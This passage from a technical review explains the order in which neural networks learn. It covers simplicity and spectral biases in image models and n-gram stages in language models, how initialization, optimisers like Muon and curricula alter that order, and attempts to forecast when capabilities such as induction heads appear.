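| averages and pairwise correlations only | about 50 steps |
| simpler image generator | about 1,000 steps |
| better image generator | about 2,000 steps |

For the first 50 steps, then, the network gained nothing from any pattern involving more than two pixels at a time. Four other designs gave similar results, including a vision transformer, which has no convolutions. A ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet learned in the same order, so small random starting weights are not the cause.

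Refinetti and colleagues also studied a single neuron that learns to separate two classes of points. Its boundary between the classes is always a straight line, but the direction of the line changes in stages. At first it depends only on the average of each class, then also on how the input values vary together within a class, and finally on higher-order statistics. The distributional bias therefore occurs here without any increase in the complexity of the function.

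Belrose and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, as they had with Pythia and artificial text. They trained networks on real images and tested them throughout training on synthetic images that matched only low-order statistics. To a person, these images look nothing like an aeroplane or a frog, but the networks' accuracy on them rose early in training, then fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the values of single pixels than on images that also matched pairwise correlations. Early in training, some networks did better on images with independently chosen pixels than on real photographs.

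They also edited real photographs. In one, they adjusted the pixel values of a Pekinese dog to match the goldfish class, which made the fur slightly red but left the dog easy to recognize. Early in training, networks on CIFAR-10 often assigned the edited images to the class they had been adjusted to match. When the edit also transferred pairwise correlations, one network assigned more than 40% of the images to that class after about 1,000 steps. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to the edits.

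The rise and fall shows that the networks rely on simple statistics only temporarily, as in Pythia's n-gram stages. The effect was small on handwritten digits, where averages and pairwise correlations are enough to produce recognisable images.

### Pixel correlations before edges

In the Fourier transform of an image, each wave has an amplitude (its height) and a phase (its position). Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, use this distinction to separate simple statistics from complex ones. In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as patches of cloth, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations between pixels. Higher-order patterns such as edges, which appear where many waves line up, depend on the phases. Combining the phases of a bird image with the amplitudes of a snake image produces what looks like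 a noisy bird.

Researchers trained a two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. Early in training, the network classified the swapped images about as well as the originals, so it was relying on amplitudes, which determine the correlations between pixels. Later it did worse on the swapped images because it had begun to use the phases, which carry information about edges. This order differs from spectral bias because it concerns amplitude and phase at any frequency.

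Phase information is hard to learn on its own. Ricci and colleagues analysed a single neuron that has to tell random images from images that differ only in the phase of one wave. Both kinds have the same averages and pairwise correlations, and they first differ in patterns among four pixels. If all waves have equal amplitudes on average and the neuron trains on one new image per step, it makes no real progress in far fewer than N³ steps, where N is the number of pixels, but succeeds given well over N³·log²N. For a 16 by 16 pixel patch, N³ is about 17 million, although the theorem is about very large N and does not give exact step counts.

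Real networks use phases much sooner. In natural images, the amplitude of a wave falls roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, so a few slow waves dominate. Setting all amplitudes to the same value delayed learning considerably. When the researchers instead gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, only the phases distinguished cotton from lace, yet the network learned much faster than when all amplitudes were equal. A ResNet-18 trained on ten broad classes from ImageNet showed the same pattern.

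Ricci and colleagues explain this with a version of the single-neuron model in which a few waves are much stronger than the rest. The neuron first aligns with all the strong waves, including the one whose phase matters, and then drops those that do not help. Based on a calculation, they conjecture that the number of steps needed falls from about N³ to little more than N. The strong waves speed up learning even though their strength carries no information about the class.

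### Coarse faces before fine ones, in some networks

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) derived how a linear version learns during training. It learns each direction of variation in the images separately, in a time inversely proportional to the variance in that direction, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In pictures of faces, the directions with the most variance describe the overall shape and those with the least describe fine texture. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why image generators often get details such as fingers and lettering wrong.

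The prediction held only partly in nonlinear networks. A fully connected network trained on small pictures of faces produced rough outlines before details, but a hundredfold drop in variance made learning only about five to nine times slower, instead of the predicted hundred times.

In a convolutional network, the design that many image generators use, the order almost disappeared. Early samples showed small, locally consistent patches instead of a blurred face, and directions with very different variances developed at about the same time. Wang and Pehlevan attribute this to the small filters, which affect many directions at once. Narrow convolutional networks, with four channels instead of 128, learned more slowly and showed a clearer order. So the strength of a pattern in the data doesn't by itself predict when a network learns it, because the architecture determines which patterns can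 grow independently.

### A linear rule before a complex one

Simplicity bias can also refer to the kind of function that a network learns. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks with linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight and add up the results. They measured how much information a network's answers give about the correct labels, then subtracted the information they still give once the linear classifier's answers are known. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier can explain.

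Early in training, a linear classifier explained almost all of the network's performance. In one test on CIFAR-10, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's success when the two first performed equally well. A random classifier of the same accuracy would account for 31%. As training continued, the network improved in ways that the linear classifier could not explain, but it kept what it had learned earlier, even after fitting every training image.

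The tasks included telling animals from objects, but the 80% figure comes from an arbitrary split, with aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer on one side and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks on the other. A network that starts with a linear rule therefore does not necessarily start with a natural category. The result also shows only that a linear classifier gives mostly the same correct answers as the network, not that the network's own boundary between the classes is straight.

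People may have a similar bias. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort eight drawings of bees into "good" and "bad". The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two options for each. A rule based on one feature was right more often than chance but failed for some bees. Both the people and small neural networks learned to sort the bees that fit such a rule before the exceptions.

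The researchers measured a rule's complexity by its sensitivity, which is the number of the three features that would change the answer if changed alone. For "short wings are good", the sensitivity is 1 for every bee. Reversing the answer for two bees that differ in all three features raises the average sensitivity to 1.5. For a rule that depends on whether a bee has an odd number of three particular traits, it is 3. Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks. It is closely related to response frequency, since both describe how easily a small change in the input changes the output. But with only eight bees, the task is far simpler than recognising objects in photographs.

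### When each effect puts broad classes first

All these effects depend on which patterns are strong, but they measure strength differently:

| Effect | What sets the order | Broad classes come first if |
|---|---|---|
| learning of modes in linear networks with a hidden layer | how strongly inputs and labels vary together | more items and properties follow the broad split |
| spectral bias in very wide networks | how similar the inputs are to the network | similar inputs usually belong to the same broad class |
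| distributional simplicity bias | how many parts of the input a statistic combines | broad classes differ in averages or pairwise correlations, and narrow ones only in more complex patterns |
| function-level simplicity bias | whether a linear rule can do the job | a linear rule separates the broad classes but not the narrow ones |

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics adds another measure of simplicity, the number of working units. Zhang and colleagues showed that attention models can learn in stages this way even when all the patterns are equally strong.

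Spectral bias and progressive differentiation in linear networks differ most clearly in the role of the labels. Suppose a very wide network sees photographs of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The kernel is 1 for each photograph with itself, 0.5 between the two animals and between the two plants, and 0.2 between an animal and a plant. The error on animal versus plant then shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the error on canary versus salmon at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The error on separating the canary and rose from the salmon and oak also shrinks at a rate of 0.5.

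Adding properties that only the canary and the rose share does not change these rates, because the kernel depends on the photographs and the network, not on the labels. In the linear network with a hidden layer, adding two such properties for each pair was enough for it to learn the cross-cutting split first. The two theories therefore make the same predictions for ordinary taxonomies but different ones when many properties cut across the taxonomy.

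The distributional bias can also favour a grouping that doesn't match the class hierarchy. When Refinetti and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two broad groups, they put birds with ships and other vehicles rather than with animals, because photographs of birds and ships often have blue backgrounds. A network that relies on average colour would learn this division more easily than the one between living and non-living things. Their experiments with imitation images leave open whether learning simpler statistics first causes networks to learn broad classes before fine ones, because they did not test ImageNet, where each of the 1,000 classes would need its own image generator.

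These conditions often occur together in photographs. Images of animals tend to resemble one another more than they resemble images of vehicles, so the same split can be smooth, visible in simple statistics and partly achievable with a linear rule. An early split between animals and artifacts in a classifier could therefore come from any of the effects in the table, and we can't tell which from the split alone.

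The effects are easier to tell apart in language models. Token embeddings start out random, so similarity between single tokens cannot cause a model to learn the distinction between plants and animals early. If a model does learn it early, the cause must be the text, where words for plants occur in similar contexts.

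## What can change the order, and do early stages leave lasting marks?

Two networks can learn the same data in different orders. The starting weights and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) can each make the stages less distinct. In one simplified case, the optimiser reverses the order. Changing the sequence of training texts has had a much smaller effect.

### Starting weights

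A network with large starting weights can fit its data by changing each weight only slightly. Its internal features then barely change, which researchers call lazy learning. Small starting weights usually lead to rich learning, in which the features change to suit the task. The linear networks that learn broad distinctions first are examples of rich learning.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks exactly for starting weights between these extremes. They found that the difference in strength between the two layers matters as well as the overall size of the weights. If c and d are again a mode's strengths in the first and second layers, training leaves the difference λ = d² − c² unchanged. The growth equation for the mode's overall strength a then becomes

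τ · da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) · (s − a)

If the layers start equally strong, λ is zero and this is the earlier equation. If λ is large, the square root barely changes as a grows, and every mode approaches its final strength at the same rate. For the four living things, with a starting strength of 0.001, the halfway times are:

| λ | What all four share | Animal or plant | Single items |
|---|---|---|---|
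| 0 | 1.49τ | 2.15τ | 3.45τ |
| 0.1 | 0.87τ | 1.21τ | 1.81τ |
| 2 | 0.28τ | 0.31τ | 0.33τ |

At λ = 2, the finest distinctions get halfway only about 20% later than the strongest mode.

Dominé and colleagues also examined what the layers represented after training on a hierarchy of living things. When the layers started equally strong, both reflected the hierarchy. When one layer started much stronger, it represented all items as equally different, and only the weaker layer reflected the hierarchy. In that case, a researcher could find or miss the broad groups depending on which layer they examined.

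The overall size of the random starting weights has a similar effect. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, increasing this size gradually shortened the plateaus, but at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers with small starting weights needed more training steps when the data contained more exceptions to a general rule. With large starting weights, they needed about the same number of steps for every data set.

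The size of a network's starting weights can also affect which solution it reaches. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), transformers learned to sort by one of two methods, only one of which works on longer inputs. With very small starting weights, each method appeared in about half of the runs. With very large ones, nearly all runs ended with the method that fails on longer inputs. The results for intermediate sizes were hard to predict.

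### How often each pattern occurs

In the linear theory, a distinction that occurs half as often in the data takes about twice as long to learn. If 80% of the training examples are about the canary or the salmon, instead of 50%, each animal occurs 1.6 times as often as in balanced data, and each plant 0.4 times as often. The distinction between canary and salmon is then half learned after 2.2τ instead of 3.45τ, and the distinction between oak and rose after 8.6τ.

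The network also learns what the oak and the rose have in common only about half as fast as it learns the distinction between canary and salmon. It therefore learns a narrow distinction between common items before a broad category of rare ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model similarly separated two common classes before it recognised the rare ones.

### The optimiser

Most of the theory assumes plain gradient descent, but developers of large models use other optimisers. A recent one, Muon, has spread quickly because it trains models faster. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Muon splits the gradient of each weight matrix into modes and gives them all the same strength, so strong and weak patterns in the data get steps of the same size.

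Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Muon on two-layer linear networks. All the modes grow at the same speed, so the weak ones, which have less far to go, finish first. By the halfway rule, the network learns to tell canary from salmon before it learns to tell animals from plants. They also found that a simplified attention model learned its heads one by one under gradient descent but all together under simplified Muon.

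Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this result depends on computing each step from the whole data set. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. For a single mode, simplified Muon keeps only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 for one mode and 0.2 for another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy gradient is positive 54% of the time for the first mode and 58% for the second. The average steps are 0.08 and 0.16, so the stronger mode again moves about twice as fast.

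The formulas from the two papers give these halfway times for the living things, relative to the animal–plant mode:

| Training method | What all four share | Animal or plant | Single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 |
| simplified Muon, whole data set | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| simplified Muon, very noisy batches | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 |

Noise restores the order, but the stages are closer together than under gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz found that adding layers separates them further.

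Their evidence for large networks is less direct. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet and a language model with 162 million parameters, and smaller batches gave weight matrices with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many modes a matrix uses. In the language model, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. They measured rank at the end of training, so the results don't show the order in which either model learned anything. Neither paper tests whether a language model trained with Muon goes through the n-gram stages in the usual order.

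### Sorting the training text

Developers can try training a language model on easy material first, as teachers usually do with students. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. They cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and changed only the order of the samples. One order was random. The other three sorted the samples by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs.

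To compare the runs, Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model to them, a statistical method that divides a series of measurements into a few recurring states. In this analysis, the models with 14 million parameters went through the same sequence of states under all four orderings, and only the time spent in each state differed. Sorting by word frequency kept the models longer in one state, and the other two sorted orders kept them longer in another.

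The orderings did affect some results. In the smaller models, the loss began to rise late in training under random order, and training was more stable under the sorted orders. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on one type of grammar test, while sorting by word frequency lowered it by about 14 on another. The differences in stability mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters. At 1 billion, Elgaar and Amiri had the resources to compare only random order and verb variety.

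They note that their scores are only rough measures of difficulty, and that sorting by them also changes where the text comes from. The word-frequency ordering, for example, put more computer code early and more general web text late. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the source.

The finding of a single shared sequence also depends on a model with five states, a number the researchers chose in advance to match earlier work. In that work, the main phases of Pythia's training run from roughly step 1,000 to 10,000 and from 10,000 to 100,000. Pythia relies most on single-word frequencies before step 1,000, so the study does not test whether a curriculum could rearrange the n-gram stages.

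### Grammatical errors that start early

A model can leave an early stage and still keep some of its mistakes. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model of Meta's OPT design on a collection of 100 million words. They tested it on the 67 sets of sentence pairs that Choshen and colleagues had used. For each set, they compared the model's average perplexity on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity is high when a model gives a sentence a low probability. They did this for the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints:

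| Early preference | Late preference | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| grammatical | grammatical | 34 |
| ungrammatical | grammatical | 9 |
| ungrammatical | ungrammatical | 24 |
| grammatical | ungrammatical | 0 |

One of the 24 sets, on irregular plurals, did come out right in the last few checkpoints, so 23 errors lasted to the end.

Manna and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the bigram stage. One test compares "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A model that relies on word pairs will therefore prefer the ungrammatical sentence. To prefer the grammatical one, it has to connect "irritating" with the missing object at the end. By the time it can do this, the wrong preference may be hard to reverse.

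They checked this explanation by judging each set by hand. They excluded five of the 24 sets because the sentences were odd or badly matched, and another five because the model barely preferred either version. Word pairs, or in one case possibly runs of three words, explained 12 of the remaining 14. Word pairs also explained all 30 of the testable sets that the model got right throughout.

The two exceptions both involve reflexive pronouns such as "himself". In one set, the grammatical sentence has an ordinary pronoun and the ungrammatical one has a reflexive. Ordinary pronouns are far more common, so simple word statistics should have favoured the grammatical sentence, but the model still preferred the ungrammatical one. In the other set, the model seems to match the reflexive to the subject of the whole sentence instead of the nearer subject, a preference that neighbouring words cannot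 explain.

The evidence that these errors are permanent is weaker than the evidence that they start early. Manna and colleagues report a single training run and had not yet built a bigram model to test their judgements. Their settings had the learning rate rising for the first 32,000 steps, but the last checkpoint came at step 30,800, so the rate was probably still rising when their measurements ended. The finished model was also less accurate overall than a 5-gram model. Such errors are not always permanent, since the small GPT-2 model that Choshen and colleagues tested recovered from some early errors on the same sets.

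### Early features take up more room

Early learning can also leave a mark that does not show in a network's answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had the easy task of copying one input, while another had the hard task of reporting whether four other inputs contained an odd number of 1s. By the end of training, both outputs were always correct.

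The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature.

The easy feature may explain more of a network's representation because the network learns it first or because it is easier. To separate these causes, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more. The gap closed only when they also counted how the networks represented every pattern of the four inputs, not just the odd-or-even answer. A network can encode a hard feature in many ways, so looking only for the final answer misses some of its representation.

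How often a feature occurs also matters. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variation than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network was equally accurate on both.

The pattern has exceptions. Convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers (ResNets) learned an object's colour faster than its shape, but in one experiment they represented shape more strongly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also changed the result. In some networks trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser, the hard feature ended up taking slightly more of the representation than the easy one.

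These differences can mislead researchers who study only the strongest directions in a network. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the top two directions, they saw two clusters that matched the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. From such a plot, a researcher could conclude that a network had learned only a broad distinction when it had also learned a fine one.

### When an early stage becomes a trap

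Language models move past the unigram and bigram stages, as Belrose and colleagues showed for Pythia. Predicting from word pairs alone leaves some error in almost every sentence, and training to reduce this error pushes the model to use more of the context. In Jones and McClelland's small transformer, the relation word alone did not determine the answer, so training kept pushing the model to use the name of the living thing as well.

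If a simple pattern already gives the right answer, that pressure disappears. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) studied data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted every label. The networks used only the simple feature. When the researchers scrambled that feature, the networks did no better than guessing, but scrambling all the complex features made no difference. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A medical image classifier could fail in the same way if it relied on a mark left by one hospital's scanner and then received images from another hospital.

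Dragutinović and colleagues dispute the conclusion of some later papers that Adam or Muon would be safer than gradient descent because they have a weaker simplicity bias. They added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position gave away the label, and then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because its preference for the strongest pattern led the network to rely mainly on the digit's shape. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned both the pixel and the shape at once.

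The preference can also help a network learn a general rule. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs. Training included only some combinations of source and output. With gradient descent, the network learned a common rule that also worked on the combinations left out of training. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training data equally well but failed on the new combinations.

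The grammatical errors in OPT probably fall between those that further training corrects and those that persist. The training text contains sentences that contradict the model's preference, but they are rare compared with the word pairs that support it. Whether a model overcomes such errors may depend on how much text it sees.

Longer training helps less once a network makes no errors on its training data. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent on small batches and a low learning rate, every version classified at least 99.5% of the training images correctly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest.

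Extending training to 5,000 epochs left this gap almost unchanged. A higher learning rate together with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, cut it to 0.3 percentage points. Weight decay keeps changing a network after the errors are gone, so it can remove an effect of the starting weights that training on the data no longer corrects. Das and colleagues did not test whether it also weakens the features a network learns first.

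## Can the order predict when a capability or feature will appear?

The starting weights, the optimiser and the mix of training data can all change the order of learning, so a forecast has to account for them. It is easier, and takes less information, to predict that a model will learn to copy a word before it learns to translate one than to predict the training step at which it will start translating, or whether a model of a given size will ever do so.

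| Forecast | Example | What one must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| order | Will the model copy before it translates? | how strong the two patterns are relative to each other, and whether one builds on the other |
| training step | Will it have induction heads by step 1,000? | the same, plus the learning rate, the amount of text per step and the starting weights |
| model size or amount of data | Will a model with 1 billion parameters learn to add? | how the pattern ranks against everything else in the training text |

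For a two-layer linear network, the halfway formula predicts both the order in which modes are learned and the step at which each is learned. If the hidden layer has fewer units than the data has modes, the network learns only the strongest modes. Nobody has a list of the modes in a large collection of text, so researchers have instead fitted rules to earlier training runs or planted artificial patterns in the data whose strength they know.

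### Which of two things comes first

The order of learning is the easiest part to forecast. The language models that researchers have tested, which span several designs and a wide range of sizes, matched the frequencies of single words before those of word pairs, so a new model very probably will too.

For more useful abilities, the best evidence comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten open models on 91 tasks. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and each was tested at about 20 checkpoints over the first trillion tokens of training. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as copying a word, putting it in capitals or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks together. For example, one required turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got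 more than 80% of the answers right.

Across all 45 pairs of models, the orders in which the two models learned the tasks had an average correlation of 0.81. Models learned copying early, then changes such as capitalisation, then word forms, then translation, and finally harder and combined tasks. The correlation was 0.93 between OLMo-2 7B and 13B, but only 0.64 between OLMo-2 13B and the smallest Pythia model. A developer could therefore best forecast the order from an earlier model of the same family. Some of the agreement reflects difficulty rather than timing, because tasks that a model never learned count as tied for last.

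The agreement also depends on the fixed 80% mark. When Liu and colleagues measured each task relative to the model's own best score, as the halfway rule does, the correlations dropped substantially. They suspect this is because weak models reach their poor best scores early. The halfway rule suits theories about the shape of learning curves, but forecasting when a model will gain a capability requires a fixed standard.

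Knowing a task's components helps predict when it will appear, though less than one might expect. In 54 of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues checked, the combined task appeared no earlier than either component. In 19 cases it appeared before one component, and in 3 before both.

They also estimated the whole learning curve of a combined task without using its own scores. For each task, they extracted a function vector, the internal summary that a model builds from a few examples. They estimated the combined task's accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracy of tasks with similar vectors. The estimates explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model, and were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. The method could save an evaluator some tests, but it cannot forecast accuracy at the next checkpoint, because it needs the other tasks' scores at the same checkpoint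 and builds the vectors from prompts that the model already answers correctly.

### At which training step

The most precise timing rule concerns induction heads, the attention heads that copy patterns from earlier in a text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, researchers trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per training step) from 4 to 512 and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. For each run, they recorded when attention to the right token began its sudden rise. The number of steps until then followed

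U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The formula has no term for the number of parameters, because model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion. These are its predictions for four set-ups, the last of which is Pythia's:

| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Predicted step | Text seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million tokens |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million tokens |
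| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million tokens |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million tokens |

When each training step contains more tokens, induction heads appear after fewer steps but more tokens. The Pythia figure fits Xu's measurements, which show that the head that later became Pythia-1B's strongest induction head was only beginning to attend to the right token after 1 billion training tokens.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and repeated runs with different random starting weights gave similar timings. But the amount of text per step varied by a factor of several thousand, so a rule could miss single runs by a wide margin and still have a high correlation. The formula has no term for the learning rate, which sets the pace in the linear theory. It is safest to apply the formula to training set-ups similar to those it was derived from.

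Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the text. The researchers generated text from real word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities. One was how often a token reappears after an earlier pair, as the second A does in "A B … A". The other was how often B then follows again. Across 60 models, the boundary between success and failure lay near

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

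If such a reappearance accounts for 10% of tokens, the old continuation has to follow about 37% of the time, and if it accounts for 1%, 89% of the time. A developer could measure both quantities before training. But the boundary comes from a two-layer model with a context of 64 tokens, and on real text none of the models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer formed induction heads.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, started from theory instead. Attention is sparse when a model reads from only one or a few positions, as both heads of the induction circuit do. In their simplest task, a sequence has T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and only the last token determines the answer. The model has to learn where to look and what to do with what it finds. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token supplies only 1/T of what it reads.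 As Bietti and colleagues found for induction heads, the output weights have to learn first, and with such a faint signal they learn slowly. The wait before the loss has fallen by a share ε is approximately

(√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T)

With d = 64, T = 256 and ε = 0.8, this gives about 7,600 units of time. Doubling the sequence length raises the time to about 16,600. Showing the relevant token B times in each sequence has the same effect as making the sequence B times shorter.

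Small transformers followed the same trends, but with different numbers. In the simple task, the wait grew with T to the power 0.80 instead of about 1. In a second task, the model had to recall which token was paired with a given one, which requires an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs in this task made the wait almost five times as long. Repeating the relevant pair within the sequence sped up learning by a factor of up to 4, and using a few tokens more often across sequences did so by a factor of up to 2. With too much repetition, however, the model could succeed by picking the most frequent value, a strategy that fails on text without repetition. Zucchet and colleagues found that the exponents change with the task, the architecture and the optimiser. A forecaster can expect each effect to go in the same direction in a new model, but would need new test runs to measure its size.

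Longer sequences delayed learning in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found the same in another controlled task. On real text, longer sequences made induction heads appear in fewer training steps, probably because each step then includes more tokens and more repeated pairs, which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right one. The results conflict less when training is measured in tokens, because by that measure longer sequences delay induction heads on real text too.

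The timing of induction heads may be unusually predictable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting weights. Capabilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns that a task requires, but the training step at which this happened varied randomly from run to run. Even a perfect theory of the data could predict only a range of steps for when such capabilities appear.

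### At what model size or amount of data

The older model, from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills, called quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. In this model, the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p, where p is the share of predictions that the skill helps with. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, a larger network learns more of the less frequently useful skills.

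Suppose there are only five skills, each equally helpful wherever it applies. The numbers here are invented, with the first skill taking 1,000 steps and each one needing a million parameters:

| Skill | Predictions it helps | Learned at step | Model size needed | Removable loss left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closing a quotation mark | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 32% |
| continuing a numbered list | 1 in 40 | 4,000 | 2 million | 15% |
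| naming a country's capital | 1 in 90 | 9,000 | 3 million | 7% |
| adding two numbers | 1 in 160 | 16,000 | 4 million | 3% |
| converting miles to kilometres | 1 in 250 | 25,000 | 5 million | 0% |

The second column gives all three forecasts. A network with 3 million parameters will never learn to add, and a larger one will learn it at step 16,000. The model also explains why loss falls smoothly with size. If the k-th skill's frequency is proportional to k^−(α+1), a network that has learned n skills has a removable loss proportional to n^−α. The table uses α = 1, so learning twice as many skills takes twice the parameters and four times the steps. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for six sizes of Pythia, so doubling the parameters removes only about 6% of the removable loss. The seventh and largest size did not fit the curve.

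The idea worked well on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. They learned each one suddenly, but the total loss declined smoothly.

The evidence from real text is much weaker. To find skills in the smallest Pythia model, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients. One group involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. The loss on most tokens also fell at several model sizes, so most predictions seem to depend on more than one skill. The paper says its riskiest assumption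 is probably that everything a model learns is all-or-nothing.

Later work has kept the frequency rule and added to it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts the effect of adding parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. It proposes a "domino" version, in which some skills start to improve only after others are fully learned. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the original version to training with scarce text. Repeating text does not supply new examples of rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much unique text there is.

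The most important correction is for skills that build on one another. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), a skill's learning time is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and its difficulty depends on what the network already knows. If knowing how to continue a numbered list made adding a quarter as difficult, adding would take 4,000 further steps instead of 16,000. The network would then learn to add at about step 8,000, before it learned any capitals.

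In their experiments, the order also depended on how often each task appeared in the data. When a combined task appeared 1.1 times as often as its component, the network learned the component first, but when it appeared five times as often, the network mostly learned the combined task directly. This could explain why the language models of Liu and colleagues learned some combined tasks early, though nobody has tested that.

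None of these models explains why a small network may never learn a rare skill, however long it trains. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes that the limit is the network's room for features. In its theory, every task consists of features of different strengths, and a feature's utility is its strength times the frequency of its task. A network with room for N features ends up learning the N that have the highest utility.

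Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one makes up 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The common task's features have utilities (frequency times strength) of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, even though it could easily learn that task alone. In simulations with 32 tasks, the width at which networks acquired each feature matched this rule.

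Forgetting is part of the reason. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for many steps and then presented all the missed examples at once, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Small networks learned something from each burst, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so they retained what they learned about the rare task and built on it.

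They then tested the idea on language models of the OLMo design with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed two invented tasks into the ordinary text, which were to compare and to add symbols that stood for hidden numbers. The tasks appeared at rates from about a thousand examples per training step to one every ten steps. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were much rarer. Only larger models that saw many addition examples learned the rule well enough to answer new questions.

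This is the strongest evidence so far that frequency and size together determine what a language model learns, but it confirms a trend and does not predict the model size at which a given task will be learned. Huang and colleagues note that it is hard to count how often a natural task appears in training text, because it can take many forms, and harder still to define its complexity, so they varied only the frequency of the planted tasks.

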